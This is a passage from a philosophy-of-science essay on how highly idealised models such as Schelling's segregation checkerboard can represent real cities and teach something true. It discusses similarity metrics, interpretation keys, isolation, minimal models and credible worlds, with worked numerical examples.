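Weisberg thinks that a highly idealised model can be neither true of its target nor isomorphic to it, and that the relation between them is similarity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had objected that similarity is too easy to find, since any two things are alike in some respect. Weisberg answers with a formula, adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky, that counts the features two things share and subtracts those they do not share. He divides features into attributes, which are states and patterns, and mechanisms, which are the processes that produce them. On Schelling's board, the clusters are attributes and the rule for moving is a mechanism. The similarity of a model m to a target t is:

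S(m, t) = θ·f(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρ·f(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ) − α·f(Mₐ − Tₐ) − β·f(Mₘ − Tₘ) − γ·f(Tₐ − Mₐ) − δ·f(Tₘ − Mₘ)

Mₐ and Mₘ are the model's attributes and mechanisms, and Tₐ and Tₘ are the target's. The sign ∩ picks out the features that the model and target share. Mₐ − Tₐ contains the attributes that only the model has, and Tₐ − Mₐ contains those that only the target has. The function f turns each set of features into a number. In the simplest case it counts them, but it can give some features more importance than others. The six Greek letters are weights for how much each kind of match or mismatch matters to the modeller.

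Suppose a modeller compares two programs with a city on six features, three of them attributes and three of them mechanisms. The city's attributes are clusters, a certain average share of like neighbours, and an irregular street plan. Its mechanisms are that residents leave when too few neighbours are like them, their preferences differ, and rents sort them by income. The first program, the checkerboard, has clusters and about the right share of like neighbours, but its streets form a regular grid. Its agents leave for the same reason as the residents, but they all have the same preferences and pay no rent. The second program has the real street plan and all three mechanisms, but its neighbourhoods stay mixed, so it has no clusters and the wrong share of like neighbours.

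| | Shared with the city | Only in the program | Only in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, attributes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Checkerboard, mechanisms | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Street-plan program, attributes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Street-plan program, mechanisms | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If every weight is 1, the checkerboard scores 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −2 and the street-plan program scores 1 + 3 − 2 − 0 − 2 − 0 = 0, so the street-plan program is more similar to the city. A modeller who cares only about reproducing the pattern would set the three weights for mechanisms, ρ, β and δ, to zero. The checkerboard then scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the street-plan program 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, so the checkerboard is now more similar to the city, although only the weights have changed.

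Weisberg regards this flexibility as a strength, because scientists with different goals need different kinds of similarity. The formula also lets them trace a disagreement to the choice of features or to the weights. But using it requires knowing when a feature is shared. Suppose the city's average share of like neighbours is 80% and the checkerboard's is 76%. If only identical features count as shared, the checkerboard loses one shared attribute and gains two mismatches. Its score for attributes alone then drops from 0 to −3, the same as the street-plan program's.

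Khosrowi (2020), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, considers three readings of "shared": identical, close enough in quantity, and similar enough. He argues that none is adequate alone and proposes that different readings suit different features and purposes. Weisberg has said that quantities within some threshold of each other can count as shared. That helps with the 76%, but setting the threshold still takes the kind of judgement about similarity that the formula was supposed to analyse. The score also rates the model as a whole, whereas someone asking whether mild preferences can segregate a city needs to know whether that particular inference is safe. A model with a low overall score might still support it.

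### Wrong models and missing targets

Any account of representation has to allow for models that misrepresent their subjects. In J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, positive charge fills the whole atom and the electrons sit inside it. Such atoms could deflect a passing alpha particle only slightly. But in 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden found that a thin gold foil deflected about one alpha particle in 20,000, at an average angle of 90 degrees. Thomson's model could only be wrong about atoms if it represented them. If similarity or shared structure made it a model of atoms, the experiment would have shown that it had never been one.

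Accounts that begin with the user avoid this result, because physicists took Thomson's model to stand for atoms whether or not it fitted them. But these accounts let almost anything represent anything. Contessa imagines someone using Ernest Rutherford's model, in which electrons orbit a nucleus, with the electron standing for a hockey puck and the nucleus for the ice it slides on. That person can then validly infer that the puck orbits the ice. Contessa accepts that the model now represents the puck, though entirely unfaithfully. If he denied this because all the conclusions are false, he would also have to deny that a serious scientific hypothesis represents anything if it turns out to be wrong in every respect.

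Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen go further, arguing that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone simply says that it does, and that its usefulness is a separate matter. Suárez would not count this as scientific representation unless the shaker supported inferences about Madagascar that an arbitrary object could not. Contessa's position seems the most reasonable, but it means that calling the checkerboard a representation of Philadelphia doesn't imply that it is a good one. He acknowledges that his account doesn't explain why what happens in a model should be a guide to what happens in its target.

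Some models have no target. Scientists have modelled the ether and populations with four sexes, neither of which exists. Nothing can be similar or isomorphic to something that does not exist, and Hughes's first step also fails because there is nothing to denote. For Suárez, representing a fictional thing is no different in kind from representing a real one. DEKI uses Goodman and Elgin's distinction between a bridge-representation and a representation of a bridge. A model of a bridge that nobody built is only the former, but engineers can still learn about stability from it. Arnon Levy denies that something without a target can be a model, which is hard to reconcile with scientific practice because scientists openly build such models.

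Many toy simulations begin without a particular real target. Šešelja distinguishes three things an agent-based model can represent: actual phenomena, real-world possibilities and merely logical possibilities. UrbanSim, a set of empirically based models for guiding urban policy and transport investment, represents both actual processes and what could happen if some factors changed. Newly built and highly idealised models usually represent only a logical possibility, which may or may not correspond to a real one. In DEKI's terms, the model exemplifies something, but nobody has yet justified a key that connects it to a real target.

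### Choosing the key after the run

Since a key can translate any property into any other, people could cheat. Someone could run the checkerboard, look up a fact about Philadelphia and then write a key that translates clusters as "the city lies on the Delaware River". The claim is true, so by DEKI's standard the representation is accurate. But the run contributed nothing to the claim, because they could have reached the same conclusion with a different key if the counters had stayed mixed.

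One safeguard against rigging the key is to require that it also cover results that did not occur. The Underground map does this, since a missing line means that there is no direct train. If "the board ends up clustered" means that mild preferences tend to segregate a city, then "the board stays mixed" has to mean that they do not. The user then risks getting a result that counts against their hypothesis. A key of this kind could still be wrong. Astrologers also have fixed rules for translating the positions of the planets into claims about people's lives. The user therefore still needs a reason to think that the key is right.

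Nguyen has defended toy models along these lines. He argues that a simple, highly idealised model can be as accurate as a complex one if people interpret it properly, and that it gains generality by being less precise. On his reading, the checkerboard shows that low demands lead to clusters from almost any starting arrangement. His key turns this result into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour is susceptible to segregation. A city can be susceptible to segregation without becoming segregated, just as a smoker can be susceptible to lung cancer without developing it. The claim can therefore be true of Chicago even though Chicago is not a grid and other forces are at work there.

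Alexander Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that the checkerboard can be read this way. Physicists can leave air resistance out of a model of a falling body because they know how air resistance and gravity combine. No established theory describes how mild preferences combine with rents or discrimination, so nobody can tell what the preferences contribute in a real city. Nguyen's reply is that the susceptibility is real even when other forces override it completely. But this makes the claim hard to test. A mixed city does not refute it, and a segregated city is little evidence for it because something else may have caused the segregation. Nguyen's key may therefore give a true claim about Chicago without showing why Chicago is segregated.

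Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that DEKI cannot distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. They seem to be right, since DEKI explains what a key does and when the resulting claim is accurate but not what entitles anyone to use that key. Together with Kareem Khalifa, they make justification part of representation itself. On their account, a model represents a target only if it supports scientifically justified answers to questions about it. They look for five things:

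- The conclusion answers a relevant question about the target.
- The user has interpreted the parts of the model appropriately.
- Measurements of the target have supplied the model's values.
- The result follows from the model.
- Nothing defeats the inference.

It seems more natural to say that Schelling's tabletop board represents Philadelphia with unknown accuracy than that it does not represent the city at all. The stricter view is sensibly cautious, since nobody surveyed Philadelphians before setting the model's neighbour preferences, and the board therefore appears to fail the measurement requirement. But Contessa's undemanding notion of representation allows the board to represent the city anyway, and whether each inference is justified can be treated separately. One way to justify an inference is to argue that the model's false assumptions do not affect the result.

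### Models as tools

The philosopher Tarja Knuuttila questions whether to start with representation. In her view, a model is an artefact that people make to investigate certain questions, and they learn from it by building and working with it.

Much of this view's appeal comes from the difficulties of the other accounts. Similarity and shared structure could not make the checkerboard a model of Philadelphia without a user. Once the user supplies the denotation, the interpretation and the key, it is no longer clear how saying that the board "represents" the city helps explain why we can learn from it. People also learn from models before they have chosen a target. Schelling could discover how the size of a minority affects its clusters without treating any particular board as a representation of a city.

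Building the model is itself instructive. A theorist can write that discontented people move away without saying where they go, but a programmer has to decide, and the decision affects how easily segregation sets in. The materials also matter, since coins on a table make it easy to see why one move leads to another, and a computer can easily repeat the run a thousand times. False assumptions are less of a problem if we treat the board as a tool for finding out how individual moves add up. Giving all the agents identical preferences is then a design choice that keeps the tool simple enough to use.

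*Talk about toy models* discusses the Kac ring, a simple model in statistical mechanics, and argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything. Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira wants philosophers to stop analysing models as representations altogether.

The tool view explains well how Schelling learned what to look for when many people make separate choices. It explains less well the claim that mild preferences could segregate Philadelphia, because that claim is about a city and may be false. Anyone who offers the checkerboard as evidence for it is letting counters stand for people and clusters for neighbourhoods, and needs a reason to trust the inference from one to the other. Lorenzo Sartori has therefore tried to combine the two approaches, treating models as representations while keeping the insights of the artefact view. A defender of the tool view could point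 out that people trust a thermometer because of its record, without asking whether it resembles the weather. That record comes from checking thermometers against known temperatures, and the tabletop checkerboard has no comparable one.

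## How a model with false assumptions can teach something true

Even if a model has no record of success, a modeller can argue that its false assumptions do not undermine a particular conclusion. Philosophers have described several ways to argue this, most of which work best in physics, where a well-tested theory supports the model.

### Shutting out other causes

In the early nineteenth century, the German landowner and economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen imagined a single town on a flat, evenly fertile plain with no rivers and no outside trade. He wanted to know how distance from the market affects what farmers grow. Suppose a hectare of vegetables earns 100 coins before transport and costs 10 coins per kilometre to take to town, while a hectare of grain earns 50 and costs 2. At d kilometres from town, vegetables earn 100 − 10d coins after transport and grain earns 50 − 2d. Vegetables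 pay better within 6.25 kilometres of the town, and grain pays better from there out to 25 kilometres, where it earns nothing. The farms therefore form rings around the town.

*Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (Mäki, 2019) compares idealisations to the controls in a laboratory experiment. An experimenter pumps the air out of a tube to see how gravity alone moves a feather, and von Thünen similarly imagined a plain without rivers to see how distance alone shapes farming. He knew that real plains have rivers, so his assumption was neither a mistake nor a lie. A river that made transport cheaper would stretch the rings along its banks, but distance would still affect what farmers grew.

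On Mäki's view, a false assumption often stands in for another claim that may be true. His example is an economist who sets a country's exports and imports to zero. The economist may mean that trade is too small to matter for the purpose at hand, or that the model applies only to countries with little trade. Or the assumption may just make the mathematics manageable, or a later version of the model may drop it. Only the first two claims, if true, are reasons to trust the result, since a model may be manageable only because it omits something important. Schelling could not have said that sorting by income was too small to matter, because he thought it was powerful.

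Isolation also cannot excuse every false assumption. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximise profits, although empirical studies had concluded that they do not. He compared it to the vacuum in Galileo's law of falling bodies. Mäki rejects this comparison because a vacuum removes a disturbing influence. Its counterpart in economics is the assumption that motives other than profit have no strength. Profit-seeking is the cause that remains, so it corresponds to gravity. On Schelling's board, the absence of rents is like the vacuum, and the rule that makes agents move is like gravity. If real people move for quite different reasons, leaving out rents does not justify the rule.

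### What a cause contributes elsewhere

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a result obtained in isolation can hold elsewhere because some causes have capacities, which are stable powers to contribute to an effect in many settings. For example, the Sun has the capacity to attract the Earth. If they were the only two bodies, the Earth would follow an ellipse. Other planets pull it slightly off that path, but the Sun still contributes the same force, and physicists know how to add the forces.

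Cartwright (2009), in *If No Capacities Then No Credible Worlds*, argues that to reason from the isolated case to the real one, we must assume that the cause has a stable capacity and that the model isolates it in the right way. An experiment or a model can measure what a cause contributes when nothing interferes, but the evidence that it contributes the same in other settings has to come from another source.

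Cartwright has long defended economists against the complaint that their assumptions are unrealistic. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), she compares this complaint to criticising Galileo for rolling balls down a plane he had made as smooth as possible. But she thinks that modellers need many of the false assumptions in economics to derive their results at all, and that these assumptions do not shut out a disturbing cause as Galileo's smooth plane did.

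Cartwright's example is the economist Christopher Pissarides's model of unemployment. Workers in the model lose skills while they are unemployed. Firms then expect less from the people they might hire, so they open fewer jobs, and high unemployment in one period leads to high unemployment later. To derive this, Pissarides assumed, among other things, that every worker lives for exactly two periods. Workers have to live for some length of time, and the result may depend on how long, so this assumption does not remove an outside influence the way a vacuum does. Cartwright calls such a result "overconstrained". It holds in the model's economy, but it may reveal only what skill loss does in an economy arranged in just that way.

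She gives two reasons why this happens so often in economics. The first is that economists have few accepted principles to reason from. Physicists can derive the Earth's elliptical orbit from Newton's laws and the law of gravity alone, but economists have to add details about the imagined economy until something follows. The second is pressure from professional norms. Cartwright (2025), in *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, quotes a description of the discipline in which economists must "derive the way people behave from strict maximisation theory" and may not argue from examples.

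Her other reason is that social causes may not behave like forces. She takes an example from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, whose opponents claimed that women lacked curiosity and independence of thought. Mill answered that even if women did not show these qualities, they might still have the capacity for them. People show independent thought only if others nurture, train and allow it. Removing all social arrangements would therefore not reveal the capacity in a pure form, because it needs some arrangement to appear.

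The checkerboard model has the same problem. A modeller can leave out rents but has to choose a neighbourhood size and a rule for where discontented agents move, and both choices affect how easily segregation sets in. Modellers often respond by trying several versions of an assumption, but every version still needs some rule for moving.

### Factors that make no difference

Von Thünen left out rivers, although they affect farming. The philosopher Michael Strevens instead considers idealisations about factors that have no effect on the thing to be explained. Suppose a brick breaks a window. A complete description of the cause would include the brick's colour and exact weight. Strevens removes details, or makes them less specific, for as long as the description still implies that the window breaks. The colour drops out, the exact weight becomes a range of weights, and the details that remain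 are the ones that made a difference.

His best-known example is Boyle's law, by which halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Imagine a molecule of mass m moving back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. It hits a given wall once every 2L/v seconds and transfers momentum of 2mv each time, so the average force on the wall is:

2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L

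Halving L doubles the force. The calculation assumes that molecules never collide with one another, although each molecule in ordinary air does so billions of times a second. But when two identical molecules collide head-on, they exchange velocities, so the walls receive the same impacts as if the two had passed through each other. A longer argument covers collisions at other angles.

Strevens therefore considers the assumption of no collisions useful even though it is false. If a textbook never mentioned collisions, readers would wonder whether they mattered. When the textbook sets collisions to zero and still derives the law, readers can see that collisions make no difference to it. Strevens concludes that the idealised explanation can be better than one that tracks every collision.

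Whether a factor makes a difference depends on what someone wants to explain. The derivation of Boyle's law treats molecules as points, which is harmless at ordinary pressures. At several hundred times atmospheric pressure, the molecules take up a noticeable share of the space and the law fails. On the checkerboard, rounding "one third" may make no difference to whether any clusters form, but it affects how segregated the board becomes.

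Physicists can also put the collisions back and check that the law still follows, but nobody has a theory of cities that would allow the same check for square homes or identical preferences. The philosopher Collin Rice argues that the false assumptions in some scientific models distort the factors that matter, and that nobody can divide such a model into an accurate part and a harmlessly inaccurate one.

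### A fluid made of hopping particles

Rice and Robert Batterman developed an alternative in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). Their main example is the lattice gas, a fluid simulation whose assumptions about molecules are almost all false.

Its particles move on a flat grid on which every point has six neighbours. They all travel at the same speed, each towards one of the six neighbours, and no two particles at the same point may head in the same direction. At each time step, every particle moves to the next point in its direction, and the program then deals with collisions. If two particles meet head-on, they leave in opposite directions along a different line of the grid. If three arrive from evenly spaced directions, each goes back the way it came. All other particles carry straight on. Both kinds of collision conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, which is zero.

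When physicists average the number and momentum of the particles over large patches of the grid, the averages behave like a fluid, even though no single particle does. In a simulated pipe, the flow is fastest in the middle and falls to zero at the walls. Its speed profile is a parabola, so the flow halfway between the middle and a wall has three-quarters of the top speed. Real fluids that flow smoothly through a pipe have the same profile.

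One explanation for this success is that the lattice gas and water share the right features. Batterman and Rice name three: particles affect only their immediate surroundings, collisions conserve certain quantities, and the system has the right symmetry. The symmetry matters because on an earlier square grid with only four directions, the large-scale flow depended on which way it ran across the grid. But Batterman and Rice think a list of common features doesn't answer the main question of why these features are enough, and why it doesn't matter that water molecules can move in any direction and at many speeds.

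Their answer relies on a method from physics called the renormalisation group. The physicist repeatedly replaces each small block of a system with its average, which removes many details. Eventually the description may reach a fixed point, which further averaging leaves unchanged. Systems that arrive at the same fixed point belong to the same universality class. Rice's later *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines such a class more broadly, as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences that may be drastic.

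A simpler case from probability works in much the same way. A die has six equally likely results and a coin has two, but the total of a thousand dice and the number of heads in a thousand tosses both follow a bell curve once we adjust for their different averages and spreads. When many throws are added up, the number of sides has almost no effect on the shape of the distribution. Someone who knows why this happens can use coins to learn the shape of the distribution for dice.

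Batterman and Rice say the same about the lattice gas. It can stand in for water because the mathematics puts both in the same class, which shows that their differences are irrelevant to the flow. On their view, the explanation comes from this demonstration rather than from the likeness between the two systems.

### Disputes over minimal models

The philosopher Marc Lange replied in 2015 that water and the lattice gas both belong to the class. If membership allows the lattice gas to explain water, it should also allow water to explain the lattice gas, and scientists do not offer explanations of that sort. McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, answers that neither system explains the other. Batterman and Rice want to explain why so many different systems behave alike, and the mathematical argument that groups the systems together explains this. This seems a good answer,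 but it leaves the simulation with a smaller role. Running the lattice gas reveals a surprising match with real fluids, and the mathematical argument explains the match.

Lange also argues that an explanation can be complete without answering every question it raises. If a symmetry explains how a fluid flows, it does so even if nobody knows why the symmetry exists. McKenna replies that without the wider argument, the match between the lattice gas and water might be a coincidence, and nobody would know how far an engineer could rely on it. This is a good reason to ask why the other details are irrelevant, but a weaker reason to insist that an explanation must also account for the symmetry.

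Lange also objects that belonging to the same class is itself a common feature, so Batterman and Rice are still committed to the view they reject. McKenna denies this, but Lange seems to be at least partly right, since the lattice gas would not work if it lacked the symmetry of a fluid. Batterman and Rice add a demand for proof that the remaining differences do not matter. This brings them closer to Strevens than their rejection of common features suggests.

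The term "minimal model" causes some confusion because Mäki uses it for a model that isolates one mechanism, while the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff uses it for a model that does not resemble its target, follow accepted laws or isolate any real factor. Grüne-Yanoff argues that people can learn even from such a model, because considering it may justifiably change their confidence that something is impossible or necessary.

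In *No Learning from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli (2015) objects that those who think we can learn from minimal models do not explain which properties make these models instructive. If a model has no connection with the world, people can learn about the world from it only by adding information from another source. In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli (2016) considers defining a minimal model as one whose connection with the world nobody has yet established. He replies that this definition makes it trivial to claim that we can learn from minimal models, since such a model may well be connected with the world. He also notes that Grüne-Yanoff concedes that minimal models do not support hypotheses about particular real situations without empirical information.

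Fumagalli says his criticism does not directly apply to Batterman and Rice, because they allow connections between their models and the world. Physicists can state and check the connection for the lattice gas. Anyone who cites the lattice gas in defence of a social simulation would need to find a comparable connection.

### Templates for causal hypotheses

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of economics, thinks economists often use a model as a template for hypotheses about causes, which they then have to test by other means. She does not try to show that the model's false assumptions are harmless. Her examples come from auctions.

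Suppose two people make sealed bids for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. One of them values the painting at 80. She knows only that her rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and she expects him to bid half of it. If she bids 40, she has an 80% chance of gaining 40, which averages 32. Bidding 30 gives her a 60% chance of gaining 50, which averages 30. Bidding 50 guarantees a gain of 30. Her best bid is therefore 40, half of her value, and by the same reasoning her rival should bid half of his value.

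The model implies that people in sealed-bid auctions offer less than the item is worth to them. But the derivation depends on an even spread of values, a single painting and two bidders who calculate perfectly. Real auctions may satisfy none of these conditions. Because a bidder must have some beliefs about the rival's value, not all of the conditions merely shut out disturbances, so the result is overconstrained in Cartwright's sense.

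Alexandrova would take a less definite claim from the model: "In situations of kind X, sealed bidding causes people to offer less than the item is worth to them." The model does not determine what X is, so economists have to fill it in with the features of a real auction, which may differ from the model's assumptions, and then test the completed claim by experiment or observation.

Her main case is the United States Federal Communications Commission's sale of radio licences, which began in 1994. Economists had proved theorems about auctions of single items, but the commission wanted to sell many licences together, and a licence for one region could be worth more to a company that also held the licence for a neighbouring region. No model covered the whole situation. The designers drew on theory for rules to try, such as open bidding, which lets companies learn from one another's offers and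 makes them less afraid of paying too much. Experimenters then had people bid for real money in trial auctions, and the designers used the results to adjust the rules and software. Most of the evidence that the final combination would work came from these trials.

A template is a more useful source of ideas than most guesses, because it specifies a cause and an effect and comes with a list of conditions that may matter. A lucky guess could also supply the idea, however, and the model provides no evidence for the completed hypothesis. Alexandrova's account therefore applies only where people can test that hypothesis.

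### Simulations without a confirmed theory

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes "embedded" toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from "autonomous" ones, which do not. A model of the Sun and a single planet is embedded in Newton's mechanics. It leaves out the other planets, but we can use the theory to add them and calculate what changes. The simple model of a gas is embedded in statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behaviour of large systems from the motion of their parts, whereas Schelling's model is autonomous.

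A model can borrow its mathematics from a confirmed theory and still be autonomous. Reutlinger and colleagues give the example of a model of money by the physicists Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko, who treated trade like collisions between molecules. The agents have money but no preferences or plans. In one version, two agents meet and one, picked at random, pays the other a small fixed sum if it can afford to. The total amount of money never changes. Whatever the agents start with, the money ends up exponentially distributed, with about 63% of agents holding less than the average. The incomes of most people in many real economies follow a similar curve.

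Well-tested physics supports the assumption that molecular collisions conserve energy. No comparable theory establishes that people trade at random or that their transactions leave the total amount of money unchanged. The exponential curve also depends on the exact trading rule, and it disappears if the agent who pays hands over a fixed share of its money instead of a fixed sum.

The defences that work for physics are much weaker without a theory. Modellers cannot treat mild preferences as an isolated force in a city unless they know how those preferences combine with other causes. Changing a detail and rerunning the program can show that the detail is irrelevant on the board, but not that it is irrelevant in Chicago. Batterman and Rice's method needs a mathematical description of both the model and its target. The rules for the counters describe the model, but nobody has a comparable description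 of how families move.

Alexandrova's account needs none of this, so it fits Schelling's model best. The template would be "In cities of kind X, people's reluctance to be in a local minority causes segregation." Researchers might fill in X as cities where most people rent, can afford to move and can easily find out who lives on a street. They could then ask residents what mix of neighbours they would accept, and follow who moves and where. The completed hypothesis would not mention squares or counters, so it would not matter that cities are not checkerboards. But researchers cannot set up trial cities as the auction designers set up trial auctions, and without such tests the hypothesis remains a conjecture. Reutlinger and colleagues see a more modest use for some autonomous models, which is to help people understand how something could happen without showing that it did happen that way.

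## What an invented but credible world shows to be possible

Sugden thinks that Schelling's readers can reasonably draw a conclusion about real cities even if nobody has proved the board's false assumptions harmless. He sees the board as an imaginary city rather than a simplified version of Chicago, and he thinks people can reason from it to real cities much as they reason from one real city to another.

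### Reasoning from an invented market

Sugden develops this account from Schelling's checkerboard and from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Suppose used cars are worth anything from 0 to 2,000 coins to their owners, evenly spread, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price of 1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that will sell. Those cars are worth 500 on average to their owners and 750 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At any price, the average car on sale is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no car changes hands, although each one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, the average car would be worth 1,000 to an owner and 1,500 to a buyer, and they would trade at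 a price in between.

The arithmetic proves that hidden knowledge stops trade in this market, with these valuations and this spread of quality. Akerlof wanted readers to believe the broader claim that hidden knowledge tends to reduce trade in real markets, but that doesn't follow by deduction. Listing every assumption as a condition would make the deduction valid. For example, if people lived on a checkerboard, came in two colours, and so on, their city would be segregated. But, as Sugden points out, the result is then a theorem and no longer a claim about cities.

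He fills the gap with induction, which he understands broadly as any reasoning from particular cases to more general claims. For Schelling's model, the inference runs as follows:

1. In the model world, people's reluctance to be heavily outnumbered causes sharp segregation.
2. Real people are reluctant to be heavily outnumbered.
3. Real cities are sharply segregated.
4. There is therefore some reason to believe that this reluctance causes segregation in real cities.

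Someone who knows only the first two claims can predict the third. Someone who knows only the first and third can infer the second, reasoning from effect to cause. Either conclusion could be false even if its premises are true.

People often infer what one real place is like from what they know of others. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden asks why we could not draw the same kind of inference from an invented city. He thinks the inference deserves more confidence the more credible the invented city is, meaning the more easily we can accept that it could be real, given what we know about how the world works.

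He compares such a model to a realistic novel. A novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman can call him Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich. Frank does not exist, but readers accept that he could, whereas they would not accept a man called Duck Bill Platypus. In the same way, nobody needs to object that Akerlof made cars worth exactly 50% more to buyers, since he had to choose some figure and this one is reasonable.

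A credible model's assumptions also have to be consistent with each other. If agents calculate perfectly in one decision and follow crude rules of thumb in the next, readers have reason to suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result. The assumptions must also fit what people know about real causes. Sugden thinks Schelling's model meets this condition because psychological and sociological evidence supports the assumption that many people have at least mild preferences for their own group.

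One of his own inferences shows how easily this reasoning can go wrong. He thinks the model gives some reason to believe that the extent of segregation in real cities does not depend on how strong people's preferences are. But in the model, Schelling's agents ended up much more segregated when they wanted half their neighbours to be like them than when they wanted a third. A few more runs can correct a mistake about the model, but a mistake in the step from the model to real cities is much harder to discover.

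### Similar effects with different causes

Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, objects that this step is not a legitimate induction. Philosophers often justify induction on the grounds that the cases belong to one natural kind, a group whose members share an underlying nature. We can use one piece of copper as a guide to the next because both are copper. Model cities and real cities do not form a natural kind, because different causes operate in them. Baltimore and Cleveland both have landlords, employers and banks, while the checkerboard model has only a rule for moving counters.

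Hoyningen-Huene thinks the inference is really an abduction, which goes from a fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Chicago is segregated, and places where people have mild preferences about their neighbours' colour become segregated, so perhaps Chicago is such a place. But places where landlords turn families away because of their colour also become segregated, so the same reasoning supports the hypothesis that Chicago's landlords do this. The model therefore supplies only a candidate explanation. Both hypotheses are credible, so choosing between them requires evidence about Chicago, not just credibility.

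In *Credible Worlds, Capacities and Mechanisms* (2009), Sugden compared his account of models as credible worlds with two others. The first is that models isolate the capacities of real causes, and Cartwright argues in *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?* that even models of parallel worlds generally serve this purpose. The second is that modellers explore concepts, which may later contribute to explanatory theories. Sugden maintained that his account describes an important part of scientific practice, even if many modellers would call their work exploration. But he regretted writing that Akerlof and Schelling were clearly making claims about real causes.

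In *How fictional accounts can explain*, a later reply to the philosopher Julian Reiss, Sugden (2012) says that the basic idea is similarity, and that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to explain anything. People infer similar causes from similar effects. Sugden adds that it is hard to build a simple model that reproduces a real pattern within the usual constraints of economic modelling, so success is surprising and gives some reason to think that the likeness is not accidental.

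This argument from surprise is somewhat persuasive when few models can produce the pattern, but it is weak for segregation, because Schelling and Sakoda both got similar clusters from agents with quite different motives. Sugden is also content to accept that judgements of similarity are partly subjective. An economist who believes that people usually choose rationally will find a model with rational agents more convincing than an economist who believes that they rely on rules of thumb. Sugden would judge a community of researchers by its success in discovering unexpected but predictable regularities. That is a sensible test for a community, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe a particular model that has no such record.

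Grüne-Yanoff accepts that credibility matters but thinks it supports a weaker conclusion. A credible world is one that could exist, and he thinks its credibility bears on what people take to be impossible or necessary. Calling an invented world credible cannot mean that its description is probably true, because the description is false of our world.

### Refuting a claim of necessity

A single possible case can refute the claim that something must be so. Suppose someone says that a segregated city must be full of people who refuse to live in mixed areas. If a city could become segregated without such people, the claim is false, even if no real city ever has. That possibility would not refute the weaker claim that segregated cities are usually full of such people, or the claim that Chicago is full of them.

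Another example is the hawk-dove model of the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. Animals often hold back in fights, and the model shows that this restraint could have evolved even if evolution didn't favour what is good for the species. In the model, pairs of animals compete for something worth 4 points. Hawks fight until one of them is injured and loses 10 points, while doves threaten but never fight. A hawk that meets a hawk has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, an average of −3. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 4, and two doves get 2 each on average. If 40% of the animals are hawks, a hawk's average is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a dove's is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Neither type does better, so the mixture lasts. Six animals in ten show restraint, although nothing in the model rewards what is good for the species.

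People learn more from such a case if someone believed the claim it refutes. Schelling aimed his model at propositions that begin "It stands to reason that", and enough people believed that segregation must reflect either strong prejudice or deliberate policy to make the idea worth refuting.

Sugden rejected the idea that Schelling's checkerboard model is only a counterexample. Schelling also describes players in the cafeteria of a baseball training camp, who are happy to join a mixed table but uncomfortable about being the seventh at a table with six players of the other colour. Sugden argues that this description would be redundant if the model were only a counterexample. But a counterexample to a claim about people, unlike one to a claim about counters on a grid, needs people who could exist, and the cafeteria is evidence that they could. Even if the model is only a counterexample, it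 therefore still needs some evidence about the world.

### Credible stories about impossible things

Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, asks why anyone should take a model's credibility as evidence that its result is possible. She starts from an old problem for philosophers who hold that if you can imagine a situation, you have reason to think it possible. People can apparently imagine silver with an atomic number other than 47, which is impossible because having 47 protons is what makes an atom silver. So something must constrain imagination if it is to be a guide to possibility. Philosophers call this the problem of modal epistemic friction, where "modal" means concerning possibility and necessity.

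Credible fiction can describe impossible things. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police arrest people for crimes that others foresee them committing. The story is coherent, but such foresight may be impossible because it requires causes that come after their effects, and nothing in the story reveals this. An early twentieth-century story about a giant generator that disturbs the ether would have seemed credible to readers who did not know that there is no ether. If models are credible in the same sense as novels, a credible model may also describe something impossible.

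Defenders of credibility could reply that models are credible in a special sense that rules out impossible worlds. But they would then have to say what that sense is, and they would lose the comparison with novels, which was their reason for thinking that people can recognise credibility.

A better reply is that credibility is evidence only for someone with the right background knowledge. A modern physicist, for example, would not find the ether story credible. But Sjölin Wirling argues that it is hard to say what that knowledge is for a toy model. It cannot be a confirmed theory of segregation, because credibility is supposed to explain how people learn from models that no such theory supports. It also cannot be everything people know about the actual world, since that would rule out every invented city.

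Knowledge of the laws of nature is another candidate, and Sugden mentions "the general laws governing events in the real world". This would make credibility a guide to physical possibility, meaning whatever those laws permit. But it was already clear before Schelling that no law of physics prevents tolerant people from ending up segregated. The laws of physics would also permit something as implausible as a city whose residents all move house every morning. Someone who says that segregation requires prejudice means that it does given roughly how people live and choose their homes, and a merely physical possibility does not refute this. Similarly, Sjölin Wirling notes that even if travel faster than light is possible in the widest sense that philosophers recognise, this does not refute the claim that the laws of physics forbid it.

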